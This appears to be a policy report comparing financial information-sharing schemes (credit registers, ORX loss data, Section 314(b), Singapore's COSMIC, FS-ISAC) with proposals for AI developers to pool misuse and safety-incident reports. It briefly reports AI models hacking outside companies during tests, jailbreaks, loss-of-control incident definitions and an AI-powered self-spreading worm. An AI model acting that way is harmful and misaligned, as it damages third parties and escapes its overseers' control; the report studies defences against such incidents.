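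The register covers more than 11.5 million people, organisations and groups of joint borrowers, according to a Bank of Italy presentation. Liberati, Moretti and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Il valore delle informazioni contenute nella Centrale dei rischi* that, despite the threshold, it captures about 90% of lending to companies and 60% of lending to households. About 95% of the bank lending it records, by value, is to borrowers in good standing. Most entries therefore help the customer, who can use a clean record to get a cheaper loan from another bank.

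Besides the monthly totals, lenders get an alert when another lender declares a shared customer's debt bad, and they can request the last 36 months of a loan applicant's history. They never see the names of the other lenders. Borrowers can see who reported them for free. The Bank of Italy checks that reports are formally correct, but it cannot change an entry. The lender must correct its own mistakes and may be fined for breaking the reporting rules.

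The value of the returned information is hard to measure because nearly all large loans are in the register, which leaves little to compare them with. To get a comparison group, Liberati and colleagues used AnaCredit, a euro-area dataset that includes business loans from €25,000 but does not pass them on to other Italian lenders. The researchers could therefore see loans of between €25,000 and €30,000 that rival banks could not. They followed overdrafts in 2019 and 2023. Some entered the Italian register when the bank's lending to the firm grew past €30,000, and the researchers compared these with overdrafts that had not entered. The sample contained 82,188 loan contracts at 177 banks, and 13,006 of those contracts entered the register.

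Interest rates fell after entry. In 2019 the fall was 0.21 percentage points in the quarter of entry and 0.40 points in the next. In 2023 rates did not change at first but were 0.29 points lower one quarter later. The average fall with both years pooled was 0.15 points. Liberati and colleagues applied this average to all €546 billion of performing bank loans to Italian firms and estimated a saving of about €830 million a year.

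The direction of the effect is plausible, but the annual figure is much less certain. A bank may raise a firm's credit limit because it has come to trust the firm, and might have cut its interest rate anyway. The estimate also comes from small overdrafts, while much of the €546 billion is in larger loans, often to firms that banks can learn about in other ways. Liberati and colleagues acknowledge that the extrapolation is approximate.

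### AnaCredit and the end of the German register

The European Central Bank (ECB) started work on AnaCredit in 2011 and began collecting data in September 2018. AnaCredit covers loans to companies and other legal entities, but not to private individuals. For each loan, banks supply up to 94 attributes and seven identifiers, according to the ECB's *What is AnaCredit?* (2015). Banks also report firms' names and addresses because the ECB could not otherwise add up the debts of a company that borrows in several countries.

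Before AnaCredit, the ECB relied on totals for whole countries and sectors. The financial crisis showed that these totals could hide very different developments in firms of different sizes, industries and regions, as the ECB's *AnaCredit* explains. AnaCredit instead collects data on individual loans, which the ECB can regroup to suit each new question.

This detail is expensive to collect. The ECB weighed the merits and costs of each requirement before adopting it, and national central banks may exempt small lenders. In some countries several hundred banks do not report at all. The ECB's *Regulation on the collection of granular credit and credit risk data* (2016) allows fines against lenders that fail to comply.

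The regulation permits central banks to send information back to lenders but does not oblige them to. AnaCredit therefore mainly serves the authorities, while national registers serve both the authorities and the banks:

| Register | Threshold | How often lenders report | What lenders get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | €30,000, or €250 for bad debts | Monthly | Each customer's total debt and repayment record |
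| Romania | 20,000 lei | Monthly | Each customer's debts to all lenders, without the lenders' names |
| Germany | €1 million | Quarterly | Total debt of each borrower or group |
| AnaCredit | €25,000, legal entities only | Mostly monthly | Little, and only where a central bank arranges it |

The German register will close on December 30, 2026, according to the audit firm casis. Until then the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, computes each large borrower's total debt and notifies the lenders, according to its *Reporting on loans of €1 million or more*. The Lobbyregister's *Abschaffung des Millionenkreditmeldewesens* (2025) records that a Bavarian association of cooperatives lobbied for closure, arguing that the register duplicated AnaCredit. That may well be true of the data that banks send in, but it is less true of the information they receive. Unless the Bundesbank replaces its notifications,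 German lenders will keep reporting their loans but no longer learn their large borrowers' total debts.

The ECB also plans to merge AnaCredit with three other sets of bank statistics so that it can collect data once and reuse it, according to its *Integrated Reporting Framework (IReF)* (2026). The change will take years, even though the ECB has legal powers over the banks that report to it. The timetable in RegTech Analyst's *ECB sets 2031 deadline for unified bank reporting* includes a public consultation in late 2027 and a pilot from the second quarter of 2030.

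### Private bureaus and reciprocity

A credit bureau is the private counterpart of a credit register, and lenders usually join it by choice. Some bureaus belong to the lenders and others are independent businesses. Bureaus cover fewer lenders than a register but often collect more detail, and they add data from courts, tax authorities and other sources. Italy's private bureaus often have no minimum loan size and supply information in real time, so lenders rely on them for small consumer loans.

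A bureau cannot compel anyone to report, so it depends on reciprocity, the rule that a member receives only the kinds of data it contributes. A lender that reports only defaults, for example, sees only other lenders' defaults. Every lender would like to use its rivals' records and keep its own to itself, as Jappelli and Pagano (2005) point out in *Role and Effects of Credit Information Sharing*. Bureaus therefore threaten penalties, from fines to expulsion, for members that withhold data or send inaccurate data.

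Some credit bureaus have sold reports to large customers that did not share their own records. American Express once refused to give the bureaus its records, but they kept selling to it because it bought so many reports, according to *Information Sharing, Lending and Defaults* (Jappelli and Pagano, 1999). The company later began to contribute. Italy's public register applies reciprocity strictly, while private bureaus there also give access to some firms that contribute nothing, such as utilities. A bureau funded by fees has a reason to keep its largest customers even when they don't share records, and an AI scheme that depended on two or three big developers for its budget could have the same incentive.

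### Why rivals share at all

A bank's knowledge of its customers is valuable, and sharing it helps competitors. In 1993, Marco Pagano and Tullio Jappelli proposed a reason why banks might share it anyway, which they summarise in *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Jappelli and Pagano 2000). In their model, each bank knows which long-standing residents of its area are good borrowers, but people who have just moved in are known only to their old banks. If the banks exchange records, each can lend to newcomers as safely as to long-standing customers.

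A simplified example shows the problem when banks don't share records. Suppose a bank must get back 105 for every 100 it lends. Half of its new borrowers are safe and always repay, while the other half are risky and repay in full four times out of five, otherwise paying nothing. The bank can't tell them apart, so it expects 90% of its loans to be repaid and must charge them all 16.7% interest to break even (105 ÷ 0.9 = 116.7).

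If a safe borrower's project earns only 12%, the borrower will turn the loan down. The bank is left with the risky newcomers, whom it must charge about 31% (105 ÷ 0.8 = 131.25). If their projects earn 25% when they succeed, they will refuse as well, and nobody borrows. Economists use the term adverse selection when the rate needed to cover risky borrowers drives away safe ones. With shared records, the bank could recognise the safe newcomers and lend to them at 5%.

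Sharing can reduce lending. If the safe projects earn 20% instead of 12%, both groups borrow at 16.7% without sharing. With sharing, the safe group pays 5%, while the risky group would have to pay 31% and stops borrowing. The number of loans halves, and the default rate falls from 10% to zero.

The model also predicts that banks will be more willing to share when people move often, because each bank then has to judge more strangers and gains more from other banks' records. The threat of new competitors discourages sharing, because a bank's shared records help entrants pick out its best customers. AI users switch developers easily, which should favour sharing. Fear of entrants should matter less for aggregate counts, such as the total number of attempted ransomware requests, because these would not help a start-up win customers.

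Sharing can also change how borrowers behave. When only one bank knows that a firm is sound, it can charge the firm just slightly less than an uninformed rival would and keep the extra profit. Jorge Padilla and Pagano argued in 1997 that firms foresee this and put less effort into their projects, because the bank will take much of the gain. Banks that commit to sharing what they know give up that future profit, so firms have more reason to work hard and repay.

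In a later model by Padilla and Pagano, banks tell one another only about defaults. Borrowers then try harder to repay, since one default would make every lender wary. The effect weakens if banks share more, because a borrower whom all the banks already know to be sound has less to fear from a single default. More information is therefore not always better, and a scheme's designers need to decide which behaviour they want to change before they choose what to collect.

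Sharing also helps banks that lend to the same firm, such as the one with three lenders. Each extra sum the firm borrows from Bank B makes it a little less likely to repay Bank A. If neither bank can see the other's loan, the firm may borrow too much, and both banks will protect themselves by lending less or charging more. Jappelli and Pagano conclude that lenders who reveal their outstanding loans to one another can offer more credit or better terms. Bank A needs to know only the firm's total debt for this, not who the other lender is.

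Sharing records can, however, weaken competition. Thomas Gehrig and Rune Stenbacka modelled a market in which customers find it costly to switch banks. A bank that expects to earn 10 from its private knowledge of a customer in later years can afford to give up as much as 10 now to win that customer. Once banks share their records, that later profit disappears, and the bank no longer has a reason to offer the early discount. Customers may be worse off even though every bank is better informed, which is one reason competition authorities are interested in exchanges between rivals.

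### The evidence

To test the theory, Jappelli and Pagano sent questionnaires to credit bureaus in 49 countries, received replies from 39, and found other data for four more. They also surveyed central banks about public registers. They then compared bank lending, as a share of national income, and credit risk in countries with and without information sharing, allowing for differences such as economic growth and the legal protection of creditors.

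Lending was higher and credit risk lower where lenders shared information, and this held about equally for public registers and private bureaus. Countries were more likely to have set up a public register where no private bureau already existed and where the law protected creditors poorly. These results fit the theory but do not prove that sharing increased lending, since a large credit market also gives lenders more reason to set up a bureau.

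A rough comparison also supports the prediction about mobility. Lenders buy more credit reports per person in countries where people move house often, such as Canada, Australia, Sweden and the United States.

The default rate is an awkward measure of whether sharing credit records works. If shared records help weaker borrowers get loans, the average default rate may rise even though each borrower has become more likely to repay. Jappelli and Pagano note that this makes the benefit they were looking for harder to detect. An AI scheme would face a similar difficulty, since better detection raises the number of incidents recorded.

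Laboratory experiments can separate cause from effect more clearly. In *Credit Reporting, Relationship Banking, and Loan Repayment* (2007), Martin Brown and Christian Zehnder had participants play lenders and borrowers, with and without a shared record of repayments. The record raised repayment considerably when lenders could not enforce it and most deals were one-off. It made little difference when lenders could enforce repayment or when the same pairs dealt with each other repeatedly.

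Their second experiment, *The Emergence of Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (2010), let lenders decide whether to share. They shared more often when they had trouble telling good borrowers from bad, and less often when competition was stronger. Where lenders had to coordinate, the difficulty of judging borrowers mattered more than competition. AI developers that compete hard might therefore still share, provided each finds it hard enough to judge its own users. However, the lenders were laboratory participants, who had no lawyers and no reputations or years of customer data to protect.

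Market concentration seems to discourage voluntary sharing. Miriam Bruhn, Subika Farazi and Martin Kanz compared countries in *Bank Competition, Concentration, and Credit Reporting* (2013) and found that private bureaus were less likely to emerge where a few banks dominated the market and, as the 1993 model predicts, where new banks could enter easily. A dominant bank already holds many of the records, so it gains little from the other banks' records and gives away a lot. A few companies dominate advanced AI, and by this reasoning the largest would gain the least from pooling. But the comparison is again only a correlation, and the Forum's six members have already shared jailbreaks voluntarily.

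### What carries over to a misuse count

The reporting threshold is easy to adapt by basing it on severity instead of money. Italy's use of two thresholds is an especially helpful model. Under a misuse scheme, developers could report romance scams only once they had detected 100 in a quarter, but report every attempt to get help with a bioweapon. The scheme would share the registers' weakness, because a campaign spread thinly across four developers could stay below the threshold at each, like the four loans of 19,000.

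Misuse reports need a standard form as much as loan reports do, though it could be much shorter than AnaCredit's. The ECB supports its form with a manual, published answers to reporters' questions, and automatic checks for incomplete, inconsistent or implausible figures. The automatic checks would be easy to copy. For example, if a developer's count fell from 420 to four, the collector could ask whether someone had switched off a classifier.

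The ECB can go back to individual loans to answer new questions. A collector that receives only counts cannot break them down further, so it has to choose its categories before the first report arrives.

Returning totals also works for misuse, and it requires less sensitive data. A credit register has to identify borrowers so that it can add up each firm's debts. A misuse scheme adds up everyone's attempts, so developers can leave out names and account details. Without those details, the scheme may count the same person once at each developer.

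The case for making reporting compulsory is, if anything, stronger for AI developers than for banks, because developers have less reason to join voluntarily. A bank can use a borrower's total debt the same day to decide on a loan, while a developer can use an industry total only to compare itself with the average or spot a trend. Reciprocity is also of limited use if the scheme publishes its results, because developers that report nothing can still read them. The collector would have to reserve something for members, such as more detailed categories or earlier figures.

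The analogy is weaker in what a report means. A loan has a contract and an exact amount, and the borrower knows about it, whereas a report of attempted misuse often relies on a classifier's estimate of what somebody intended. The Italian register's closest equivalent is the bad-debt label, which also depends on the lender's judgement. A lender cannot apply it solely because of one late payment, must consider the customer's whole financial position, and must tell the customer the first time it reports a loan as bad. Developers could adopt a similar rule against counting a single ambiguous prompt as an attempt, but they will often have good reasons not to tell a suspected attacker what they have noticed.

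Romania's register includes a file on card fraud, which is a closer parallel to AI misuse. Lenders report the cardholder's identity, the amount and the date they found the fraud, and the central bank updates the file online instead of once a month. The file works by identifying the fraudster to other lenders, so the equivalent for AI developers would be sharing the details of a suspect account. An anonymous quarterly count would not have the same effect. In Padilla and Pagano's model, borrowers repay because other banks will find out if they don't. A count would not deter anyone from trying to make malware, because it would not identify them to other developers.

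A misuse report can also embarrass the developer that files it. A developer that reports 420 attempts may look less safe than one that reports 30, even if it found more only because its detectors are better. Bank A loses no standing by reporting that it has lent 40,000 to a sound firm. Banks sometimes manipulate what they report, and they face a similar embarrassment when they pool records of their own losses, but they have much less to hide in an ordinary loan report.

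Borrowers can also check a credit register's entries. An Italian borrower can look up what each lender has reported, demand a correction and, if the lender refuses, complain to an ombudsman for €20. Borrowers with good records want their loans to appear, and those with disputed debts want errors removed. The register also records balances at the end of each month, so a loan that a bank forgets to report in March can still appear in April. Neither check works for AI misuse, because each attempt happens once and the user who made it will not complain if the developer fails to count it.

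## Other sharing schemes in finance

Banks also share more sensitive records than lists of loans. Since 2002 they have pooled details of frauds, lawsuits and computer failures at their own firms through ORX, a non-profit association that its members own. Some banks also warn one another about customers they suspect of crime, and many report signs of hacking to a centre called FS-ISAC.

### ORX and operational losses

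An operational loss is money that a bank loses through failed processes, people or systems, or through outside events. The definition includes legal costs but not losses from bad strategy or a damaged reputation. According to ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026), which draws on data from 79 banks, the database holds 1,292,110 events with total losses of €674 billion, or about €520,000 per event on average.

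Laycock (2011), in *Operational Risk Reporting Standards*, set out how members report. ORX has since revised the rules, but the 2011 edition shows the procedure in detail:

1. A bank records every event that cost it €20,000 or more before recoveries. It notes the amount, the country, the part of the business and the type of event.
2. Each quarter it sends ORX its full history of events, with any corrections, and its gross income. Banks have two weeks to do this, starting at least six weeks after the quarter ends.
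3. ORX runs a set of tests and gives the results to the accounting firm PwC, which asks banks about doubtful entries. An ORX working group then decides whether the data are good enough to release.
4. Members receive benchmarks and a line for each event, without the banks' names, as ORX's *Global Banking Loss Data Service* describes.

Members therefore see more than totals, and ORX has to do more to hide which bank reported each loss. Banks report the country of each loss, but ORX returns only the region. It accepts historical data from new members only when at least four banks are submitting some. A bank that leaves cannot withdraw its past events, because their disappearance could show which ones were its own. These measures work best when there are many members. Among six AI developers, an entry describing a break-in that had been in the news would identify the developer, whatever region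 was listed.

ORX counts losses with the same underlying cause as one event. If a programming error makes a bank overcharge 300 customers by €200 each, and it refunds them, the bank reports one event of €60,000. If its staff make 300 unrelated mistakes of €200, it reports nothing, even if its own books combine them into a single entry.

Under this rule, Anthropic might have reported fewer than four break-ins. It counted attacks on different companies separately, but ORX would merge any that came from the same fault in a test environment. The rule applies within one member, so a contractor's mistake that affected three developers would still count as three events. ORX's current rules, the *Banking Operational Risk Reporting Standards* (2025), include a category for industry loss events, and an AI scheme would need a similar way to link reports from different members.

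Banks sort events into seven broad types by what happened rather than why, such as internal fraud, external fraud, and technology and infrastructure failures. They must also give alleged causes, choosing up to three, but only for losses of €10 million or more. An AI scheme could likewise collect causes only for the most serious cases.

ORX also expects each member to put fewer than 10% of its events or losses in "corporate items", a vague category for matters such as misreported accounts at head office. Without a similar limit, an "other" category in an AI scheme could easily become the largest.

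The tests examine only what a bank has sent, so they can reveal an event in the wrong category but are much less likely to reveal a fraud that the bank left out. Members may also hold back some losses for legal reasons. Even an honest early figure can be far too low. ORX's *Understanding how operational risk losses mature* finds that losses from significant events can keep growing for years after the first report, which is one reason for members to send their whole history every quarter.

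ORX publishes a summary and keeps the details for members, so a bank that contributes nothing gets much less. The 2026 summary also shows why categories matter. Total losses in 2025 were the lowest in five years, but the severity of technology and infrastructure failures nearly tripled.

### Scaling losses to a bank's own size

A bank that has never had a large fraud cannot tell from its own records how likely one is, so it uses data on losses at other banks. Banks adjust these figures for size, because a loss at a very large bank may be a poor guide to the risk at a small one.

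Na, Couto Miranda and colleagues (2005), in *Data Scaling for Operational Risk Modelling*, tested a simple rule using data from the Dutch bank ABN AMRO and from other institutions. They supposed that the total loss in a week equals a constant multiplied by gross income raised to some power λ. If λ is 1, a business with twice the income has twice the losses. They estimated λ separately for total losses, for the number of events and for the average size of an event:

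| Measure | Estimated λ | Effect of doubling income |
|---|---|---|
| Total losses | 1.06 | About 2.1 times as much |
| Number of events | 0.77 | About 1.7 times as many |
| Average loss per event | 0.29, not statistically significant | No clear effect |

The number of events followed income less closely than total losses did, and within ABN AMRO's own business units it showed no significant relationship to income. Na and colleagues attributed this to loose record-keeping. Staff disagreed over whether to record one event of 10 million or ten events of 1 million, which changes the count but not the total. The study compared only 14 business lines and units, so the exact values of λ deserve little weight. The counting problem is still serious for AI, because safety incidents have no common unit like the euro and an AI scheme would have to rely on counts, the less dependable measure.

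The US central bank uses a more elaborate method, which the Federal Reserve's *Operational Risk Model* (2025) sets out for its 2026 stress test, an exercise that estimates how large banks would fare in a severe recession. These banks must report their losses to the Federal Reserve, so it does not depend on a voluntary pool. It treats common and rare losses differently. For common ones it uses the bank's own average, without adjusting for size. For the largest 1% of losses relative to assets, it borrows from all the banks:

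- Size: a loss of $30 million at a bank with $300 billion in assets is 0.01% of assets. At a bank with $100 billion, the same event becomes a loss of $10 million.
- Frequency: the Federal Reserve averages the bank's own rate with a rate based on the whole industry. If a bank's history suggests 0.5 such losses over nine quarters and the industry's suggests 1.5, it uses one.

A computer then draws a random number of large losses around that average, picks their sizes from the pool and adds them up. It repeats this 250,000 times for each bank and type of event. The Federal Reserve uses the 93rd percentile of the results, because four severe recessions in 60 years is about a 7% chance a year.

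The Federal Reserve relies on research that found a link between size and severity only among the largest losses. Na and colleagues could easily have missed this link because they averaged large and small losses together.

AI developers could use one another's incident data in the same way. Suppose a developer has had no serious incidents in 20 million agent runs, while members as a whole have had two for every 20 million. Averaging the two rates gives one incident per 20 million runs, which is probably a better guide to the developer's next 20 million than zero. But averaging gives a developer with excellent safeguards only half the credit for them. In banking, *Quantifying and Stress Testing Operational Risk with Peer Banks' Data* (Abdymomunov and Curti, 2020) addressed this problem by adjusting for the quality of a bank's risk management as well as its assets, and its estimates became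 more stable. The paper could use supervisors' ratings of the banks, but AI developers have no supervisor that rates them.

Two smaller features would also work well for AI developers. The Federal Reserve leaves out the latest two quarters when it estimates how often losses occur, because banks report some losses late. It also proposed subtracting cash and other liquid assets from its measure of size, since these can grow for reasons unrelated to operational risk, much as automated traffic can inflate a developer's conversation count.

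### Section 314(b)

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American financial institutions tell one another about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. They share this information directly, without a central body collecting it. Before contacting another institution, a bank files a notice with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, and checks that the other institution has filed one too. Both must keep the information confidential and use it only for permitted purposes, such as deciding whether to open or keep an account.

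In return, the bank gets a safe harbour, which is legal protection from liability for sharing. McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026) explains that this protection also covers failing to tell the person concerned. Banks may not reveal that they have filed a suspicious activity report, the formal notice to the government, unless they are filing it jointly.

On June 12, 2026, FinCEN confirmed that banks could use the scheme for suspected fraud. They can share information in real time, in any format, even if the suspect is not a customer of the bank that receives it. They can also report attempts that never became transactions, which makes the scheme an unusually close parallel to sharing information about attempted AI misuse. The U.S. Department of the Treasury gives examples that an AI developer's investigators would recognise, such as IP addresses, several accounts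 with nearly identical details, and logins from distant places.

Few institutions take part. Sphinx's *FinCEN 314(b) Information Sharing*, a vendor's guide, puts participation at about 6,100 out of more than 324,000 businesses that file reports under US anti-money-laundering law, or less than 2%. That share may understate the scheme's reach, because just ten filers sent about 45% of all suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2024 (FinCEN, 2025). Neither figure measures how often participants share information or how many criminals they catch by doing so.

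The safe harbour is also legally uncertain. Daniel Stipano, a former official at a US bank regulator, pointed out in American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that the statute covers money laundering, not fraud, and that no court has tested it. FinCEN's broader reading rests on guidance, which a later administration could rewrite. A bank's lawyers may reasonably want firmer legal protection before they approve sharing information with a competitor.

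### Singapore's COSMIC

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, opened a platform called COSMIC in April 2024. MAS developed it with six large commercial banks: DBS, OCBC, UOB, Citibank, HSBC and Standard Chartered. According to MAS (2024), sharing was voluntary at the start and concerned only business customers. It covered three risks: the abuse of shell companies and other legal entities, the abuse of trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation.

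COSMIC offers three ways to share. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed digital platform for FIs to share information* describes them as MAS first proposed them:

- Request: a bank that sees warning signs in a customer's behaviour asks another bank with a link to that activity for information.
- Provide: if the behaviour crosses a higher threshold, the bank sends what it knows to the other banks involved without waiting for a request. Each of them must then reassess its own customer within a reasonable time.
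- Alert: in more serious cases the bank puts the customer on a watchlist that warns all the participants.

A bank may share information about a customer only if the customer shows several red flags. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Financial Services and Markets (Amendment) Act 2023*, MAS gives banks the list of flags and the thresholds privately so that criminals cannot adjust their behaviour to avoid them. AI developers would have the same reason to keep detailed detection rules secret, although readers of a published count would still need a general definition of what was counted.

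MAS planned to add more institutions and kinds of risk, and later to make sharing compulsory in higher-risk cases, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Bill passed to establish platform for financial institutions to share information*. The system started with six banks, all of which had helped build it, and this probably made it easier to agree on the thresholds.

### Joint monitoring in the Netherlands

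Five Dutch banks went further and pooled their transaction data. ABN AMRO, ING, Rabobank, Triodos and Volksbank agreed in July 2020 to set up a company, Transaction Monitoring Netherlands (TMNL), to do this. TMNL searched the data for suspicious patterns that crossed from one bank to another and alerted the banks concerned, which investigated. If a shell company received cash at one bank, moved it to a second and sent it abroad from a third, TMNL could see the whole chain, even though each bank saw only one ordinary payment.

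Dutch banks started a joint transaction monitoring project before the law permitted collective monitoring. Ropes & Gray's *Transaction Monitoring Netherlands* (2020) reports that they expected an amendment to allow it. The government proposed a bill that would have let banks exchange details of all transactions and outsource their monitoring. ACAMS's *Dutch banks forge ahead with joint transaction monitoring* lists the Dutch central bank and two ministries among the project's supporters.

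The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation allows banks to exchange information in partnerships, but mainly about higher-risk customers, whereas TMNL screened payments in bulk. In February 2024 a Dutch newspaper reported that the arrangement did not comply, according to Mondaq's *Joint approach to money laundering by Dutch banks under fire*. That July the banks decided to wind down the existing operation and look for a model that would fit the regulation (O'Donoghue, 2024, *Shock as Dutch banks' AML coalition, TMNL winds down operations*).

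Privacy critics had objections beyond the legal details. One argued in PrivacyWeb's *Dit betekent nieuwe Europese wet voor vooruitstrevende witwasaanpak Nederlandse banken* that banks are supposed to act as gatekeepers for their own institutions, but TMNL had them monitoring the wider system, which is closer to the government's job. The same objection would apply more strongly if AI developers sent all their users' conversations to a joint company. Narrower sharing may still be possible. Projective Group expects in its *EU-Anti-Money Laundering Framework Alert* (2025) that the new EU rules will leave more room for partnerships than earlier Dutch efforts had.

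### FS-ISAC

The Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or FS-ISAC, is a non-profit that financial firms set up in 1999 to warn one another about security threats. A bank that discovers a phishing campaign or new malware sends in the technical details, under its own name or anonymously. FS-ISAC's analysts review the submission and circulate a warning, which other members can use to block the same attack.

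Each warning carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, a standard set of handling rules that security teams in many industries use:

| Label | Who may see the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it |
| Amber | People in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need to know |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| Green | The wider security community, but not the public |
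| Clear | Anyone |

A developer could share a working jailbreak under the red label and a general description of the weakness under the green label. The labels depend on trust because they don't stop a recipient from forwarding a message. Anonymity makes follow-up questions harder to ask and can hide the fact that two warnings came from the same bank.

The warnings also can't be used to count attacks, because one warning may describe a single email or a campaign that reached thousands of people, and members have no reason to report an attack that everybody already knows how to block. By contrast, reports of ORX events arrive months later, too late to stop anything, but they follow rules that make the events comparable with each other.

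### Innocent customers

A customer wrongly suspected by one bank can go to another, but if banks share their suspicions, they may all refuse the customer, who then loses access to banking altogether. Similarly, if AI developers shared their suspicions, a security researcher or crime novelist whose questions looked malicious to one developer could lose access to the others' models too.

Even a good classifier can flag many innocent users. Suppose a developer has 10 million users, 1,000 of them malicious, and its classifier catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent ones. It will flag 900 malicious users and about 10,000 innocent ones, so more than nine in ten of the people on its list will have done nothing wrong. If the developer and five competitors ban everyone on the list, each of those innocent people will be banned six times, and each ban may look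 like confirmation of the others.

MAS offers several safeguards. It requires multiple red flags before banks share information, which should remove many weak suspicions. A spokesperson told The Straits Times that legitimate transactions should not trigger sharing (*New digital platform allowing banks to exchange information on suspicious customers launched*). Banks may use the information only to deal with financial crime. They can ask a customer to explain unusual activity, and a bank that receives a warning must make its own assessment.

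That last safeguard could help a great deal if the second assessment were independent. Another developer's check with the same error rate but unrelated mistakes would wrongly flag only about ten of the 10,000 innocent users. But the two checks wouldn't be independent, because the second reviewer knows that someone else is already suspicious, and the novelist will ask every chatbot the same alarming questions. A compliance officer also risks more by keeping a criminal as a customer than by turning away an honest one.

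Customers can do little about a warning because they usually do not know it exists. MAS advises against telling people that they are on the list, since this could tip off criminals, and section 314(b) protects American banks that stay silent. By contrast, Italian borrowers can challenge entries in the credit register, and users whom Anthropic bans can appeal. Judging the safeguards properly would require knowing how many customers banks have listed by mistake, which neither MAS nor the banks appear to have published.

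An aggregate count avoids most of this harm. A wrongly flagged user makes the total slightly too high but does not lose an account with anyone else.

### Matching the schemes to AI records

| Scheme | Unit shared | Collector | Voluntary or compulsory | Legal protection | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORX | One operational loss | ORX, with PwC handling queries | Voluntary to join, then full reporting | ORX's articles of association | Omitted losses are hard to find |
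| Section 314(b) | A suspicion about a person or organisation | None | Voluntary | Safe harbour in US law | No court has tested it |
| COSMIC | A suspicion about a business customer | MAS | Voluntary at launch, with compulsory sharing planned | Singapore statute | Customers on the list are not told |
| TMNL | Payment records | A company the banks owned | Voluntary | Dutch reform that the banks were waiting for | Conflict with EU law |
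| FS-ISAC | A technical sign of an attack | FS-ISAC | Voluntary | A temporary US law of 2015, which lapsed for six weeks in 2025 | Warnings do not add up to a count |

ORX is the best model for safety incidents. A developer knows or can find out what its own model did, and serious incidents are rare enough that staff can describe each one individually and correct the description later. The main change needed is to the threshold. ORX accepts an event only if it cost at least €20,000, which excludes near misses because they usually cost nothing. An AI scheme would have to base its threshold on potential as well as actual harm.

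Developers would need more than one of these schemes to share information about misuse attempts. For quarterly totals, they could keep ORX's timetable, common categories and corrections, but report counts instead of a line for each event, because there are far too many attempts to describe individually. They should share a new jailbreak the same day through something like FS-ISAC, which is roughly what the Frontier Model Forum already does. The identity of a dangerous user is the hardest case. COSMIC's request step suits it better than a watchlist, because a developer that suspects someone of seeking help with a bioweapon could ask the others about that one person without labelling the person a criminal everywhere.

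## Choosing who collects the reports

In finance, central banks run the credit registers, the banks themselves own ORX, and Singapore's regulator runs COSMIC. AI developers that want to pool reports can similarly choose a body of their own, an independent organisation or the government. Their choice is harder than that of banks reporting ordinary loans, because whoever collects incident reports will hold a list of each company's failures.

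For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked sharing incidents and threat information as the second most important priority for AI security, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. They ranked information sharing sixth for cost-effectiveness. The group was small, and several of the paper's researchers work for Irregular, the firm that ran the tests in which Meta's and Google's models hacked outside companies.

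### Comparing the collectors

| | Industry body | Independent third party | Government agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Frontier Model Forum | NCMEC, for child-abuse reports | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Developers' trust | High among members | Depends on who funds and staffs it | Low if the agency or its allies can punish them |
| Coverage | Members only | Whoever joins, or whoever the law names | Every developer the law reaches |
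| Power to compel | Can expel a member | None of its own | Can lead to fines |
| Later use of a report | Members' agreement sets limits, but a court can override them | The same, unless a law adds protection | Other agencies may use it, unless a law forbids this |

An industry body is the quickest to set up, and the Forum already has the support of its members' lawyers. Its weakness is its limited coverage of developers. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists only four of the Forum's six members among the signatories of the September accord, and neither group includes a Chinese developer.

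Gaps like these can make a count misleading. Suppose the developer that reported 420 of the 1,000 misuse attempts in the earlier example stays out. The total is then 580, and if that developer joins a year later, the total rises by 72% with no change in misuse. An industry body cannot prevent this because it cannot make a company join.

An independent third party can avoid the problem if a law compels companies to report to it. NCMEC, for example, is a private non-profit that passes companies' compulsory reports to the police but does not fine anyone itself. Without such a law, an independent collector depends on the developers for its data and probably its budget, and like the credit bureaus, it could struggle to challenge its largest funder.

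A government agency can compel reports, but developers have recent reasons to be wary of one. On June 12, 2026, after the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found, the US government forced Anthropic to take down its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and disputed the decision, and it restored access on June 30. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) describes the government's control as seemingly punitive and arbitrary, and trust between the two sides as low. A company will hesitate to report a weakness if it expects the government to respond by taking its best model off the market for 18 days.

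Developers also need to know who else in government will read a report. The most likely federal recipient is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests advanced models. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISSI, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If that continues, a technical report meant for engineers could reach political staff.

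A collector that relies only on developers will miss some incidents. Once a company releases a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), it cannot see what people do with the copies. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that freely available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that reporting should therefore extend to the companies that deploy models. A public body could take reports from those companies and from victims more easily than an association of developers could.

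### California, New York and the EU

Developers already owe reports to several governments:

| Channel | What to report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | A new state office |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | The European Commission's AI Office |
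| Federal key practices | Control incidents and near misses | Voluntary | CAISSI and the National Security Agency |
| White House demand | Security incidents involving a developer's models | Immediately | Under discussion |

The state and EU terms described here come from the laws as first adopted or announced. Legislators have been revising AI laws quickly, so a developer should check the current text before relying on a deadline.

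SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025, covers developers of the largest models. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the bar for catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
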